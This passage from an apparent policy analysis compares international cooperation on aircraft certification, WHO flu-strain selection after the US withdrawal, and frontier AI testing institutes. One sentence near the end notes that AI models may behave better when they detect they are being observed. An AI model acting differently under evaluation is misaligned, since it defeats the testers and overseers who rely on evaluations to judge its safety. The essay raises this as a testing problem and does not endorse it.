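Other wealthy countries began to pay for their own shipments, which left WHO more money to help poorer ones. By February 2026, WHO officials said the number of shared viruses had risen again. They did not publish figures showing whether the new samples covered the same regions as before. Dan Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, told NPR that the recovery was not a return to normal, because WHO was still short of money.

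The other centers already had the skill to continue. When European drug regulators met to choose strains for 2026–27, the London center presented WHO's worldwide data, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Amended EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* (2026). WHO is adding centers in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong to help poorer countries build up their laboratories. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) does not connect these new centers with the American withdrawal, so WHO may have added them anyway.

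The CDC in Atlanta never stopped work altogether. In October 2025 its representative prepared a presentation on worldwide flu viruses for the FDA's advisers (Kondor (2025), in *Global Influenza Virus Surveillance and Characterization*). CDC scientists joined the Istanbul meeting online a month after the United States formally left WHO, and the list of nine advisers included people from Atlanta and Memphis. The government said the CDC scientists would provide technical expertise and share data, and that this did not change its position on WHO.

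Jernigan had feared that the experts would have less incentive to choose viruses that mattered to Americans. But in February, two of the three viruses recommended for vaccines made in cell cultures came from the United States, one from Missouri and one from Pennsylvania. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that WHO made its next recommendation on schedule in September and named the same viruses.

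It is harder to tell whether the loss of samples made any vaccine worse. Experts chose the 2025–26 northern vaccine in February 2025, before most of the decline, so its poor match with subclade K is weak evidence that the loss did harm. They chose the 2026 southern vaccine that September, after the decline, and picked a close relative of subclade K. Serum raised against that relative recognized many subclade K viruses well. More samples might have led to a better match, but nobody has shown that they would have. A poor match in the laboratory also doesn't reliably predict poor protection. The 2025–26 vaccine worked better than scientists had expected, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*.

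The clearer losses are in money and influence. Jernigan thinks in-person discussion among researchers matters, and American scientists now have a weaker part in it. The CDC's credibility has also suffered at home. In 2026 it removed two measles deaths from its website after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., questioned Pennsylvania's findings. Texas Public Radio's *As diseases loom, CDC's response to measles deaths stirs fears* (2026) quotes public health experts who fear that officials could interfere with flu figures next. There is no evidence that they have, but foreign laboratories judging the CDC's data must now consider the risk of political interference as well as the quality of its scientists.

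So far the network has behaved as Keohane would expect, though this is an easy test, because every country wants a good flu vaccine and the Americans kept taking part. An earlier dispute supports Verdier. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, objecting that companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The laboratories could not settle the dispute themselves, and WHO's member governments took until 2011 to agree on a framework that linked access to viruses with a share of the benefits.

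### Aviation, influenza and AI side by side

| | Aviation | Influenza | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does another member have equal skill? | Yes. EASA certifies Airbus aircraft. | Yes. Several centers do the same work as Atlanta. | Yes, at the UK institute, but much of its best work needs American models. |
| Can others examine the object without the leading country's help? | Partly. Aircraft fly everywhere, but a full check needs the manufacturer's design data. | Yes. The viruses infect people in every region. | Yes for open-weight models. Tests of unreleased closed models need the developer's help. |
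| Do members have legal powers of their own? | Yes. Each authority can ground an aircraft or refuse to approve it. | Yes. Each country or region approves its own vaccines. | Only the EU has substantial powers over frontier models. |

The AI network looks more skilled than its dependence on the United States might suggest. The UK institute has more money and staff than the US center, and other members have learned to run agent tests without the Americans. But while EASA can keep its engineers in practice on Airbus aircraft whatever Boeing does, no American ally in the network has a frontier developer beyond the US government's reach. British testers could lose much of their practice if American companies stopped giving them access to new models.

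Much of the difference between influenza and AI comes from whether outside laboratories can get what they need to study. An open-weight model is a little like a flu virus, since any competent laboratory can study a copy and the US government cannot recall the copies. The network's joint tests used open-weight models, so they could continue when the US center dropped out. A closed model before release is more like an aircraft design that only the manufacturer has.

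Even then, EASA can get the files, because Boeing needs its approval to sell an aircraft to European airlines and so has a strong commercial reason to answer questions. EASA has both the skill to judge a design and the power to keep it out of the market. In AI, the UK institute has most of the skill outside the United States and the EU AI Office has the power, so neither can do alone what EASA did with the 777X. The AI Office has also yet to use its strongest measures.

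### Where the comparison breaks down

The Boeing 737 MAX lost the world's trust because its two crashes were public and investigators recovered the flight recorders. A failure in an AI model may be much harder to detect. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the developer holds most of the records, and foreign institutes may never learn that an American evaluation missed the danger. They would then have no obvious point at which to stop relying on American evaluations.

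Aviation authorities also roughly agree on what they are deciding, which is whether a design meets the airworthiness standard. Disputes over the 777X concerned how to read existing rules. AI institutes have no such standard to interpret, so two of them could not resolve a dispute about a model in the same way.

The European approach is harder to copy for AI because models become outdated much faster than aircraft. EASA could add a year to the certification of an aircraft that airlines would fly for decades, but an AI model delayed by a year would no longer be a leading product. Influenza experts work to a fixed calendar that matches the needs of vaccine manufacturers, whereas AI developers choose their own release dates.

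Flu viruses, unlike AI models, have no owner with trade secrets. Countries may argue about who profits from a sample, but sharing one does not normally expose a company's most valuable product. AI models are also harder to test because, unlike viruses, they may behave better when they can detect that they are being observed.

Finally, Keohane was writing about established arrangements whose members had already learned how much they gained from them. WHO's influenza network had operated for more than 70 years before the United States left, and the FAA and EASA had worked under their agreement for more than seven years before the first MAX crash. The AI network had held only its opening meeting when the new US administration took office in January 2025. Its members were still forming the habits that Keohane thought a dominant power often helps to create, and they had much less to lose by abandoning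 them.
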